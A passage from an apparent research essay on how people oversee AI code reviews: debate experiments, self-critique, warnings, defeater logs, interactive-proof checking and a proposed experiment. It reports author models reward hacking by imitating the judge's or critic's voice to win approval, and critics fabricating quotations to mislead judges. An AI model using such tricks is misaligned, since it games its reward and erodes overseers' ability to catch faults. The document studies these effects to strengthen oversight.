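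Debate helped in three of the five debater-judge pairings. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. So the critic helped judges tell right solutions from wrong ones, and didn't just make them more suspicious. In the experiments that gave people explanations for both sides, people mostly didn't get better at telling right from wrong.

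In the other two pairings, debate made no clear difference, and the critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also verified claims less often once a critic had spoken, with the rate falling by tens of percentage points. They treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise instead of a claim to test.

That drop is a warning about using debate for oversight. Like an answered objection, a real opponent can make an overseer think someone has already looked for problems, and the overseer has more reason to think so. If the opponent finds only the lock, an overseer who trusts the process may be less likely to ask about permissions than one who knows that nobody has challenged the review.

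Five pairings are too few to establish when debate works. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, a June 2026 update that adds mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal say that the judge needs a minimum level of capability for debate to help. This would fit the first result, since a judge has to be able to test a critic's claim to benefit from it.

### What training teaches an author and its opponent

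For years, most debate experiments used debaters that hadn't learned from winning or losing. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training models to debate could make judges more accurate.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without an opponent. An author model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether each final answer was right. Without an opponent, the author's reward was the share of eight judge votes in its favour. In debate, a critic attacked the solution before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the author. The same model played the author and the critic, while the judge model stayed fixed during training.

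When the author was trained for approval without an opponent, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Among other tricks, it learned to insert comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, the prompts' name for the critic. It did this in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

An answered objection does something similar, but the author openly writes both the critic's lines and its own. Kenton and colleagues don't report how often the imitation Bob raised an objection rather than praising the solution, so their result doesn't show that training produces answered objections. It does make the idea more plausible, because the imitation occurred alongside high rewards for wrong answers.

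The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial. Training never altered the judge, so the change must have come from what the author wrote. This is good evidence that training for approval can produce text that reduces a judge's scrutiny, at least when the judge is an AI. The solutions contained other tricks, such as authoritative language and claims that the problem was flawed, so it isn't clear how much the imitation contributed.

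With an opponent, the author stopped imitating the judge and the critic, and the judge kept working through solutions step by step. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without an opponent and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. Accuracy also stayed high as training continued, which matters more in practice than the slightly higher peak, because developers who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training.

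### Opponents that mislead the judge

The critic also learned tricks. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer attacks, which the judge found convincing, and it soon won on almost every problem. Limiting it to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, but a short limit also makes it harder to explain a subtle mistake. Even with the limit, the critic often complained about ambiguous wording in the problem. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did so, because it received no reward for agreeing.

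When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem. Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment in which a critic misled the judge with spurious criticism, although the authors' solutions kept improving.

A self-objecting author therefore tends to choose an objection that makes wrong answers look safe, while an opponent's attack can make right answers look wrong. A simple calculation shows how gullible an overseer can be before an opponent does more harm than good.

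Suppose an overseer would otherwise approve all of 1,000 answers, including 200 wrong ones. An opponent finds the real fault in 100 of the wrong answers, and the overseer always recognises it. The opponent makes up a fault in each of the other 900, and the overseer believes a share s of these. The overseer then misses 100(1 − s) wrong answers and rejects 800s right ones:

$$\text{mistakes} = 100(1 - s) + 800s = 100 + 700s$$

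This is below the original 200 mistakes only if s is less than about 14%. If a missed error is twice as harmful as a false alarm, the opponent is worth having as long as s is below a third. Either way, the overseer has to check the opponent's claims too. An overseer who rejects the billing change because the opponent sounds alarmed will reject many safe changes for the same reason.

The experiments gave conflicting results on how much the opponent needs to learn. Arcadia Alignment generated many solutions to each problem and favoured those the judge scored highest, rather than training its models. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for high scores made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic prevented this, and selecting the most effective criticisms made no clear difference. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that didn't learn alongside the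 author was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment's main experiments used only 28 questions, and selecting among existing solutions gives an author less chance to find new tricks than training does. A fixed critic may be enough until the author learns to get around it.

### Asking a model to criticise its own answer

The same AI can write both an answer and useful criticism of it if nothing rewards it for defending the answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to summarise passages and to point out flaws in summaries. The models learned by imitating people's examples, so training did not reward them for choosing objections that were easy to answer. Their criticisms did not include replies.

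The researchers then asked people to list the flaws in summaries, with or without eight criticisms from the model.

| | Without the model's criticisms | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who found a flaw that the writer had planted | 27% | 45% |
| The model's own summaries in which people reported a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Reported flaws that the writer considered valid | 73% | 71% |

The first and last rows come from summaries that people deliberately made misleading. The writers knew which flaw they had planted, and they judged whether the other reported flaws were valid. This check was important because the people reporting flaws might have accepted bad criticisms from the model. They apparently did so no more often than they made bad criticisms of their own.

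People reported about 50% more flaws with the model's help, mostly by adopting its criticisms. They adopted about as many criticisms as the number of flaws people found without help, which implies that people with help found only about half as many flaws on their own. They may have stopped looking sooner, or the model may have already listed the flaws they would have found. For an overseer, the total matters more if the model's list is good, but people finding fewer flaws themselves matters when the list omits the worst one.

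Saunders and colleagues also asked whether the models pointed out every flaw they could detect. A model might recognise that an answer is bad without explaining why. To measure this, they generated two answers to a question and chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. The other used its written criticisms, and preferred the answer whose criticism people considered less serious. If Q is the quality of the chosen answer, the gap between detecting flaws and voicing them is:

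$$\text{gap} = Q_{\text{own estimate}} - Q_{\text{written criticism}}$$

A positive gap means the model's estimates contain information about quality that its criticisms don't convey. The gap was positive for summaries and a type of logic puzzle, but negative for addition and reading comprehension questions. As the models became more capable, their criticisms improved, but the gap on summaries stayed about the same.

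A model can have a positive gap without hiding anything. It might recognise a careless writer's style and predict that the summary has a flaw without being able to identify it. In the billing review, an AI could pick up signs that a change is flawed and still write only about the lock, because that is the problem it can describe.

These models are now old, and their gap is a poor guide to what current ones leave unsaid. More recently, Kenton and colleagues used known right answers to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. This gap differs from the earlier one because the critic might explain a flaw clearly and still fail to persuade the judge. The result suggests that getting a model to say what it knows solves only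 part of the problem.

### Rebutting an opponent before they speak

Debaters can use answered objections too, by rebutting the opponent's best point before the opponent makes it. The billing reviewer might write, "My opponent may worry about permissions, but customers have to log in before they can edit anything." This sounds reassuring but doesn't address the worry, since logging in shows who a customer is but not which invoices belong to them.

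In theory, a self-objection could inoculate a judge who already finds the author's opening convincing, making the judge more resistant to objections, possibly including ones the author hasn't answered.

But the opponent in a debate can reply that no line of code checks who owns the invoice. The author also takes a risk by bringing up permissions, because the opponent might not have thought of them. If nobody will challenge the author's review, the author faces neither problem.

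Some debate formats encourage debaters to rebut objections before an opponent raises them. In the main experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic spoke last, so the solution's author could answer an objection only by anticipating it. The researchers warned the author in the prompt that an opponent would look for any error and that the solution had to withstand the criticism. They don't report how often authors rebutted criticisms in advance, or whether doing so worked.

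For example, Carro and colleagues print a debate about whether the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research. In the first turn, the debater for the true statement gives its own case and then attacks the claim that supersonic flight wasn't viable. It hasn't yet seen the opponent's argument, but it knows which statement the opponent will defend.

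That debate used simultaneous turns, in which each side writes before seeing the other's argument for that round. This gives both sides the same opportunity to rebut early. With sequential turns, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before responding and also gets the last word.

Speaking order seems to affect AI judges. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. When the debaters took turns, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings. If early rebuttal strongly protected the first speaker's case, we would expect the judge to favour the first speaker instead.

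However, the choice of sides may have contributed to that result. Before each sequential debate, one model chose its side after reading about an imaginary judge who disagreed with its views. Models often switched sides to please this judge, although the real judge had no such instructions, and they were less persuasive when they argued against their own views. If the model that chose usually spoke first, it would often have had the weaker case. The experiment had no human judges and its questions had no agreed answers, so it can't show whether speaking second helps a false answer win.

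Giving the author a final reply has had mixed effects. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues found that a final reply helped only when they weakened the judge, even though the author's reply used bold text, capital letters and accusations. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, a reply improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal mathematical proofs.

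None of these experiments compared the same debate with and without an early rebuttal, or tested whether such a rebuttal makes people check an opponent's later evidence less. They also did not establish whether human judges favour the second speaker, or whether letting an opponent reply is enough to undo the effect of an objection the author has already answered.

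## Which review procedures and warnings keep overseers checking?

The most promising procedures have overseers look for problems before they read the AI's objections, and test the code before they accept its replies. Warnings take less time and can make people harder to persuade, but they can do this even when the persuader is right. All the evidence is indirect, because researchers don't seem to have tested any of these measures in AI reviews where the AI answers its own objections.

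### Warning people about the tactic

Lawyers use a version of the self-objection called "stealing thunder", in which a defence lawyer brings up the worst evidence against the client before the prosecution can. The psychologist Kipling Williams describes it in Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005). Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) tested the tactic on mock jurors in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*. It worked even when the lawyer did nothing to play the evidence down, because jurors reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging. But it stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used the tactic on them.

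This result is encouraging for warnings but less so for open objections. If a lawyer can soften a jury's reaction to bad news by volunteering it, even without rebutting it, an AI might reassure an overseer just by raising an objection and leaving it open. The jurors' warning also had advantages over a standing notice in a review tool, because it came from one lawyer and referred to something the opposing lawyer had actually done.

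Warnings may not work as reliably elsewhere. Another experiment varied whether a speaker rebutted the damaging fact and whether people knew about the tactic, and the results didn't fit the researcher's predictions. Time to think may also matter, since in one mock trial, stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts only when jurors had little opportunity to think through the evidence. If overseers are similar, giving them longer to review each change might help as much as a warning.

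John Banas and Gregory Miller tested a warning about inoculation in *Inducing Resistance to Conspiracy Theory Propaganda* (2013). Participants watched part of a film promoting a conspiracy theory about the 9/11 attacks. Reading a refutation beforehand, a form of inoculation, made people more resistant to the film, but less so if they had first read a warning about inoculation. The review *Inoculation Theory* lists this use of inoculation against itself alongside its uses against fake news and propaganda.

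So a warning might keep an AI's answers to its own objections from making overseers resist later criticism. But in this experiment, the refutations helped people resist a false theory, and the warning weakened that resistance.

A short warning can also reduce how much an AI persuades people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a model instructed to change their views. Some first read a paragraph explaining that language models make mistakes, can be instructed to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48% but did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI. Telling people which way the model would argue made no clear difference.

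The effect looks smaller when measured in points. People who read no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced that change by about 2 points, or about a quarter. The 48% comes from converting each topic's results into percentages before averaging them, which gives the topics different weights. The 8.4-point average is also very uncertain, with a margin of error from 0.5 to 16.3.

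### Do warnings help people tell right from wrong?

A warning that makes people reject more of what an AI tells them is useful only if most of the answers they reject are wrong. Orchinik and Rand couldn't test this because their topics had reasonable arguments on both sides.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) used topics where the AI was probably right. Each of the 2,144 participants believed something that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT was instructed not to invent evidence and argued for the economists' view over three rounds.

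Some people first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed, and saw a photograph of the head of OpenAI with one of that party's politicians. This warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Of the people who read the warning, 22% gave up the misconception completely, compared with 34% of those who didn't.

If the economists are right, the warning therefore made people less accurate. It also made them write more and argue with ChatGPT more, which could easily be mistaken for careful scrutiny. An overseer who asks the AI a series of hostile questions may likewise be no closer to finding the missing permission check.

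A more even-handed message, which explained that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, had no detectable effect on another group. The message that worked for Orchinik and Rand was also general, but it mentioned that a model might have instructions to persuade. People may discount an AI's arguments only when they have a reason to think it is taking sides. If so, a warning in a review tool that "AI can make mistakes" would have little effect, while a warning that "training rewarded this system for winning approval" might have more, provided it is true.

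Studies of misinformation have had slightly better results in helping people tell misleading content from other content. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) warned people about misleading experts on climate change and genetically modified food, and refuted their claims in advance. People then clicked on fewer unreliable headlines, but did not click on more of the reliable ones. In an experiment with 1,583 people, Mikey Biddlestone tested three short videos about manipulation tactics. All three helped people detect manipulative content, but only one clearly improved their ability to distinguish it from other content. Both studies taught people about specific tactics or claims, which is more information than a general reason for distrust provides.

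A warning can lower an overseer's threshold for flagging, but added suspicion can't restore lost discrimination. In the earlier invented example, the overseer who lost discrimination flagged 45% of wrong answers instead of 60%, and still flagged 20% of right ones. A warning that only adds suspicion can raise the 45% back to 60%, but the overseer will then flag about 32% of the 900 right answers, which is about 290 false alarms instead of 180.

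### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Overseers could write down their own verdict and concerns before opening the AI's review. The AI's list of risks then couldn't limit what they initially thought of, and they could compare it with their own.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, one of which was to have them decide first. Together, these methods reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company might have trouble getting its engineers to keep using them.

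Deciding before seeing an AI's suggestion doesn't stop people from giving up a right answer. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing the AI's suggestion.

| First answer | Right after seeing correct advice | Right after seeing wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
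| Right | 1,131 of 1,193 (95%) | 109 of 203 (54%) |
| Wrong | 200 of 481 (42%) | 19 of 283 (7%) |

When the AI was wrong, people abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had got right on their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, but accepting all the AI's suggestions would have raised it to 78%. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so we can't tell from this experiment whether seeing it first would have made them less accurate.

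In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues also had people state their own view first, but gave them far more time to check. They paid 106 freelancers to work on 48 difficult questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers estimated how likely each of two answers was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The AI was right 75% of the time, and the freelancers knew that it was usually but not always right.

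After people researched the AI's answers, they became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But their average accuracy was about 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. An overseer of the billing change could make the same mistake. They could find the lock in the code where the AI said it was and become more certain that the change is safe, even though they had checked only a claim that was true all along.

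Ten other people did the research without seeing the AI's answer. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who saw it. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may have brought both strong and weak researchers closer to the AI's own score. With only ten people, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to let the most skilled reviewers finish their own search before they see the AI's answer.

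In these studies, people recorded an answer or a probability, not a list of worries. A list might hold up better because "Who is allowed to edit an invoice?" would stay on it after the overseer read a good argument about the lock. An overseer who records only a verdict can easily change it from "unsure" to "safe" without noticing that this question is unanswered. This idea needs testing, and a list doesn't help an overseer who never thinks of permissions, though a standard set of prompts could. The AI agent that Duarte and colleagues tested found many more access-control flaws when it had to go through an application one entry point at a time, and people might benefit from the same routine.

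### Questions and objections from an AI

Another option is for the AI to supply questions instead of answers. Chen and colleagues showed one group of 18 people questions meant to make them reflect on the AI's suggestion. The questions didn't significantly improve accuracy, and people found them less useful than a plain text explanation. The paper isn't clear about their effect on trust. The text reports a significant fall, but the results table gives that figure for a different group, whose members saw charts of their own past performance and the AI's.

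Recchia and colleagues also gave half of their freelancers a list of questions to research, written by the same AI that had answered the original question. This group scored 73% and the others scored 74%, a difference that could be chance. The questions made people less willing to accept right answers, but no more sceptical of wrong ones.

In the first wave of participants, people with the AI's questions did slightly but significantly worse. This gap disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers had introduced a $15 bonus for each correct answer and made it clearer that people could take longer. But the second wave was also smaller, so it is hard to know whether these changes helped.

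The quality of the questions may explain the poor result. Experts thought only about 40% were likely to send a non-expert in a useful direction. In the billing review, "Does the lock cover this path?" would be an unhelpful question.

A separate critic with no stake in approval is more likely to ask about permissions than the AI that wrote the review. Debate experiments support using a critic, though not consistently. The critic could be a different AI model or a colleague. Companies should judge critics by whether their objections turn out to be right, not by how many changes they get rejected. Because a critic's work can make the overseer check less carefully, the overseer should write their own list of objections before seeing the critic's.

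The review tool could also show each objection alone and reveal the rebuttal only when the overseer presses a button. Unanswered objections have often made people more cautious about both right and wrong answers. The pause gives the overseer time to consider how the change could fail before the AI explains why it won't. The button is easy to build, but an overseer in a hurry could press it without thinking.

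That would be less likely if, before showing the AI's reply, the tool prompted the overseer to name a test that would settle the objection. Someone who wrote "send two edits at once and see whether both survive" could then judge whether the reply dealt with the problem. The courtroom research is a reason for caution, though, because an objection may seem less serious when the AI volunteers it, even before the overseer sees the reply.

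### Rebuttals that the overseer can test

A rebuttal such as "the lock prevents this" is more useful if it names the line of code and a test that would fail without the lock. An overseer who runs the test doesn't have to rely on the AI's fairness or on the impression that someone has already checked.

Making evidence easier to find doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that breaks an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches them to evidence in the papers. The tool marks unsupported claims. It also shows relevant claims that the answer left out, which is the kind of help the overseer of the billing change needs.

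Twenty-six NASA researchers edited AI-written text about Mars exploration in a test of PaperTrail. Each did one task with PaperTrail and another with a tool that only linked passages of the AI's answer to their sources.

| Average | Source links | PaperTrail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the AI's text left unchanged | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
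| Rating of the tool's usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

When people used PaperTrail, they trusted the AI less but kept just as much of its text. They also found the tool harder to use. Martin-Boyle and colleagues think people kept relying on the AI's text because checking and rewriting it took so much effort, and they had only about 20 minutes for each task.

However, the study measured reliance by how many words people changed, whether or not those words were wrong. Someone who checked every claim and found no mistakes would appear to rely on the AI completely, and replacing good sentences with bad ones would appear to be independence. The results show that a company can't assume reviewers will work differently because they trust the AI less, but they don't show that people missed more errors than they should have.

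Code has an advantage over scientific papers here because a computer can run many of the checks. A test can show whether two simultaneous edits corrupt an invoice, so the overseer doesn't have to compare passages by eye. But a passing test for the lock could make the confirmation problem worse, since a green tick next to the AI's rebuttal looks like support for the whole review. The tool should label what the test covers, for example "Tests simultaneous edits only. Does not test who can edit."

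### Keeping a record of unresolved doubts

Engineers who work on aircraft, railways and nuclear plants often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt part of that argument. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein built a method around defeaters at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The engineers list every doubt they can think of and try to eliminate each one with evidence. The doubts they can't eliminate stay in the record for whoever has to approve the system.

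The method separates three kinds of doubt, applied here to the argument that the billing change is safe because the code takes a lock.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undermining | The evidence | The lock might not cover this path |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the conclusion | A change can be free of collisions and still be unsafe |
| Rebutting | The conclusion itself | A customer might be able to edit someone else's invoice |

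The AI's paragraph about the lock addresses only the undermining doubt, but in ordinary prose it can seem to settle the whole matter. A log keeps the undercutting doubt open until somebody explains what else could go wrong and why it won't, so the gap is visible even if the AI never mentions permissions.

A log can also mislead. The method reports how many of the listed doubts the writers have eliminated, and an AI could improve that number by listing nine trivial doubts and answering them. A reader who sees "9 of 10 resolved" may feel reassured even though the unresolved doubt is the only important one. It is therefore safer for someone other than the AI to decide which doubts belong on the list and which are serious enough to block approval.

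People also have to act on doubts that remain open. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that an earlier safety case for the aircraft had missed the danger. The contractor had left many hazards open or unclassified without making this clear to its customer, and the people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. An overseer who trusts an AI reviewer after months of good results could likewise treat an open doubt as a formality.

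### Review as an interactive proof

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026), Zhang, Foster and Sedoc propose a more mathematical way to decide when a person has checked enough. They borrow from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. Here, the AI is the prover and the human reviewer is the verifier.

Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI claims has no conflicts. The review goes like this:

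1. Before talking to the AI, the organiser lists everything that must be true of the schedule, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once.
2. The organiser picks one requirement at random and asks the AI for the relevant entries.
3. The organiser compares them with the original records. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule.
4. Each passed check adds a set amount of evidence. The organiser accepts the schedule when the total reaches a threshold fixed in advance, and rejects it if time runs out first.

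Two things can go wrong. The organiser might accept a schedule that has a conflict (false acceptance) or reject one that doesn't (false rejection). Write q for the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the reviewer carries out correctly, c for the lowest chance that the reviewer does carry it out correctly, and a for the lowest chance that the AI gives an adequate answer when the claim is true. If these are the same for every check, then after n checks:

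$$\text{false acceptance} \le \left(1 - c(1 - q)\right)^n$$

$$\text{false rejection} \le 1 - (ac)^n$$

More checks make a reviewer less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time, the reviewer carries out 98% of checks correctly, and the AI always answers adequately when the claim is true.

| Checks | False acceptance, at most | False rejection, at most |
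| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 2% |
| 3 | 13% | 6% |
| 5 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 18% |

If the company wants at most 5% false acceptance and 10% false rejection, five is the only number of checks that guarantees both limits. Tired reviewers make more mistakes, which lowers c and may mean that no number of checks meets both limits. Zhang and colleagues also show that several small checks can be more reliable than one large one, but only if splitting the work makes each check easy enough.

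The rule about evidence makes this useful against answered objections. Only a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim counts towards the total. An explanation from the AI, however convincing, can only suggest where to look next. The AI also can't steer the random checks towards its strongest points. A reviewer who checks the lock because the AI brought it up, and finds that it works, has therefore gained no evidence under these rules that the whole change is safe.

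The guarantee depends on a complete list of requirements. If the overseer's list leaves out permissions, the random checks will never find a permissions flaw. Random checks can also take longer than checking every requirement. If a change fails exactly one of 20 requirements, even a reviewer who never makes a mistake would need 59 random draws to bring the chance of false acceptance below 5%.

Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the procedure with people, so nobody knows what values of c are realistic for code review. In their simulations, one AI model questioned another, and the answers the questioner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models. They also describe earlier experiments in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed so much about individual steps that the combined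 verdict was unreliable. Small checks therefore don't help if people can't judge each one properly without the context.

### Reviewing the billing change

These ideas can fit into one review:

1. Before opening the AI's review, the overseer lists every new way to reach the invoice-editing code and writes down who should be able to use it. They also note any other worries and a provisional verdict.
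2. The tool shows the AI's objection about simultaneous edits, along with objections from a separate critic, but no replies. The overseer writes down a test for each.
3. The tool reveals the AI's reply about the lock, with the line of code and a test. The overseer sends two edits at once, sees that the second one waits, and closes that doubt.
4. "Only the invoice's owner can edit it" is still open in the log, because neither the AI's reply nor the test bears on it. The tool won't allow approval until someone resolves it.
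5. The overseer logs in as one customer and tries to edit another customer's invoice. The edit goes through, so the overseer sends the change back.

The overseer finds the hole in permissions because permissions were on the list from the first step. The AI's reply about the lock can be just as persuasive as before, but it can't settle a doubt about permissions. A good critic may also raise permissions, which helps if the overseer forgets them. A fault on nobody's list could still get through.

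These procedures take time, and engineers who already skim their reviews won't welcome more steps. Suppose the full procedure adds five minutes to each of 1,000 changes, or about 83 hours in total. If 200 of the changes are wrong and the procedure raises the share that overseers catch by ten percentage points, they find 20 more faults, which works out to roughly four extra hours of review per fault. Finding a flaw that exposes every customer's invoices justifies that time, but finding a misaligned button doesn't. A company could therefore reserve the full procedure for changes that affect money, personal data or access, and use a shorter one elsewhere.

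It can also save the overseer's last test and run it automatically on every later change to the billing code. That way, the code is still tested for who can edit an invoice, even if the AI's review is reassuring and the next reviewer forgets to ask.

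## How could the effect be tested directly?

Researchers could test the effect by giving people the same AI reviews with and without an answered objection, and counting the faults they find that the reviews don't mention. The experiment proposed here would use code changes like the billing example. It would need about 3,000 people, because the effect is probably small.

### Five versions of the same review

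The researchers start with 80 small code changes, each in a sound and a faulty form. One might be the billing change with and without its permission check. Each change comes with an AI review that calls it safe. The review can be the same for both forms because it never mentions the code that differs.

Each person reviews eight different changes, four of them faulty, and can open any file and run tests. They decide whether to approve each change, rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is to contain a serious fault, and describe any fault they find. They know the AI is sometimes wrong, but not how often.

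Each participant reads only one of five versions throughout. Otherwise, someone who had read several open objections might keep looking for problems after the reviews stopped including objections.

| Version | What the billing review adds to its reasons for approval |
| --- | --- |
| Supporting case only | Nothing |
| Open objection | Two edits might collide. Check whether the lock covers this path. |
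| Weak answered objection | Two edits might collide, but that isn't a problem here. |
| Strong answered objection | Two edits might collide, but line 48 takes a lock, so the second edit waits for the first. |
| Separate critic | The same words as the strong version, under a label saying that another AI system raised and settled the objection |

The researchers make all five equally long by adding a neutral description of what the code does. If they added more supporting reasons instead, they would be comparing an answered objection with a stronger case for approval.

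The planted faults need to be subtle enough that reviewers can miss them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first set was too basic to challenge the models, and making harder ones meant deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. A missing permission check is an example of a fault made by deletion. A small pilot could show which faults some reviewers catch and others miss.

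After a reviewer has judged all eight changes, an outside critic comments on each one, and the reviewer can look at the code again and revise their judgment. For a faulty change, the critic names the real fault. For a sound one, the critic makes a plausible but mistaken criticism, because otherwise a reviewer who gave in every time would look perceptive. The critic comments only at the end so that reviewers don't learn how often the AI is wrong while they are still judging.

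### What each comparison would test

The main test of all three claims about self-objections is to compare the strong answered objection with the supporting case alone. If answered objections make people agree, reviewers who read one will approve more changes. If they make people resist later criticism, those reviewers will be less likely to change their minds when the critic names the real fault. If they reduce checking, those reviewers will open fewer relevant files and find fewer planted faults.

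The test of resistance must account for how many faults reviewers missed before hearing the critic. Suppose they initially miss 40 of every 100 faults after the supporting case and 46 after the answered objection. If the critic then persuades three quarters of the people who missed a fault in each group, 10 missed faults remain in the first group and about 12 in the second. That small gap comes from the initial difference in agreement. If 18 remained in the second group, that would look more like resistance. Even then, the people who missed a fault may differ between the two groups, so the researchers should also compare how far everyone's 0–100 ratings moved.

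The other versions help to separate the possible reasons for reduced checking.

| Why an answered objection might reduce checking | Result that would support this |
| --- | --- |
| It makes the AI seem fair | Checking falls less when the label credits a separate critic |
| It suggests that someone has finished checking | The weak reply reduces checking about as much as the strong one, and the open objection doesn't |
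| Its argument is convincing | The strong reply reduces checking more than the weak one |
| It draws attention away from other faults | Reviewers also find fewer planted faults after an open objection |

These comparisons can't easily distinguish a reader who thinks the checking is finished from one who just feels surer of the answer, because both would respond to the weak reply.

### What to measure

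The review tool can log most of what reviewers do, and their written answers supply the rest:

- Sources opened, especially whether the reviewer opened the file with the fault.
- Tests run, and whether any of them could have exposed the fault.
- Time spent on each file, although this is weak evidence alone.
- Faults found. The reviewer has to describe the planted fault, and a marker who doesn't know which version they read decides whether the description is right.
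- Discrimination (d') and criterion (c), calculated from approvals of faulty and sound changes.
- Revision after the critic speaks, for both real and mistaken criticisms.

Because each reviewer sees only four faulty changes, many will catch all or none of them, and the formula for d' then gives an infinite result. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding half to the number of hits and one to the number of faults. A reviewer who flags all four then has a hit rate of 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. Fitting one statistical model to everyone's judgements would avoid relying on such rough individual scores.

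The researchers should also ask separately whether a reviewer accepts the critic's point and whether they change their verdict. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's ratings, some with planted errors. They usually agreed less with the erroneous ratings than with the correct ones, but they revised their own ratings about equally often after seeing either kind (21% and 17%). That may have been sensible, since an expert who spots a mistake in the AI's rating has no reason to change their own, but it means that revision alone can't show whether someone noticed a problem.

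Asking people how much they trust the AI would be easier, but it wouldn't show whether they checked less. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who read an explanation opened less of the evidence, yet their trust and confidence were no different. People who trusted the AI more did report using the evidence less often, but trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation.

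Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe the opposite mismatch, in which a warning lowered people's trust in AI generally without reducing the influence of particular false claims. Their review found that nearly all studies measure whether people followed the AI, and far fewer measure whether they doubted or checked it. They recommend recording attempted and successful checks separately. Trust and behaviour sometimes move together. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, for example, AI explanations raised both trust and acceptance. Trust ratings are therefore worth collecting, but they can't replace the logs.

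### How many reviewers it would take

To compare the average ratings of two groups with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using the usual two-sided 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is:

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Persuasion research suggests that answered objections have an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small requires about 610 people per version, or 3,050 for all five. With 25 people per version, as in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. A difference of 0.8 would raise approval from 50 in 100 people to 79.

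This calculation applies to a graded measure such as the 0–100 rating. A yes-or-no verdict carries less information. If each person reviewed one faulty change, detecting a fall from 60% to 54% in the share of people who flag it would take about 1,060 people per version.

Having each person review several faulty changes reduces the number needed. Write k for the number of faulty changes each person reviews, and ρ for the correlation between one person's results on different changes:

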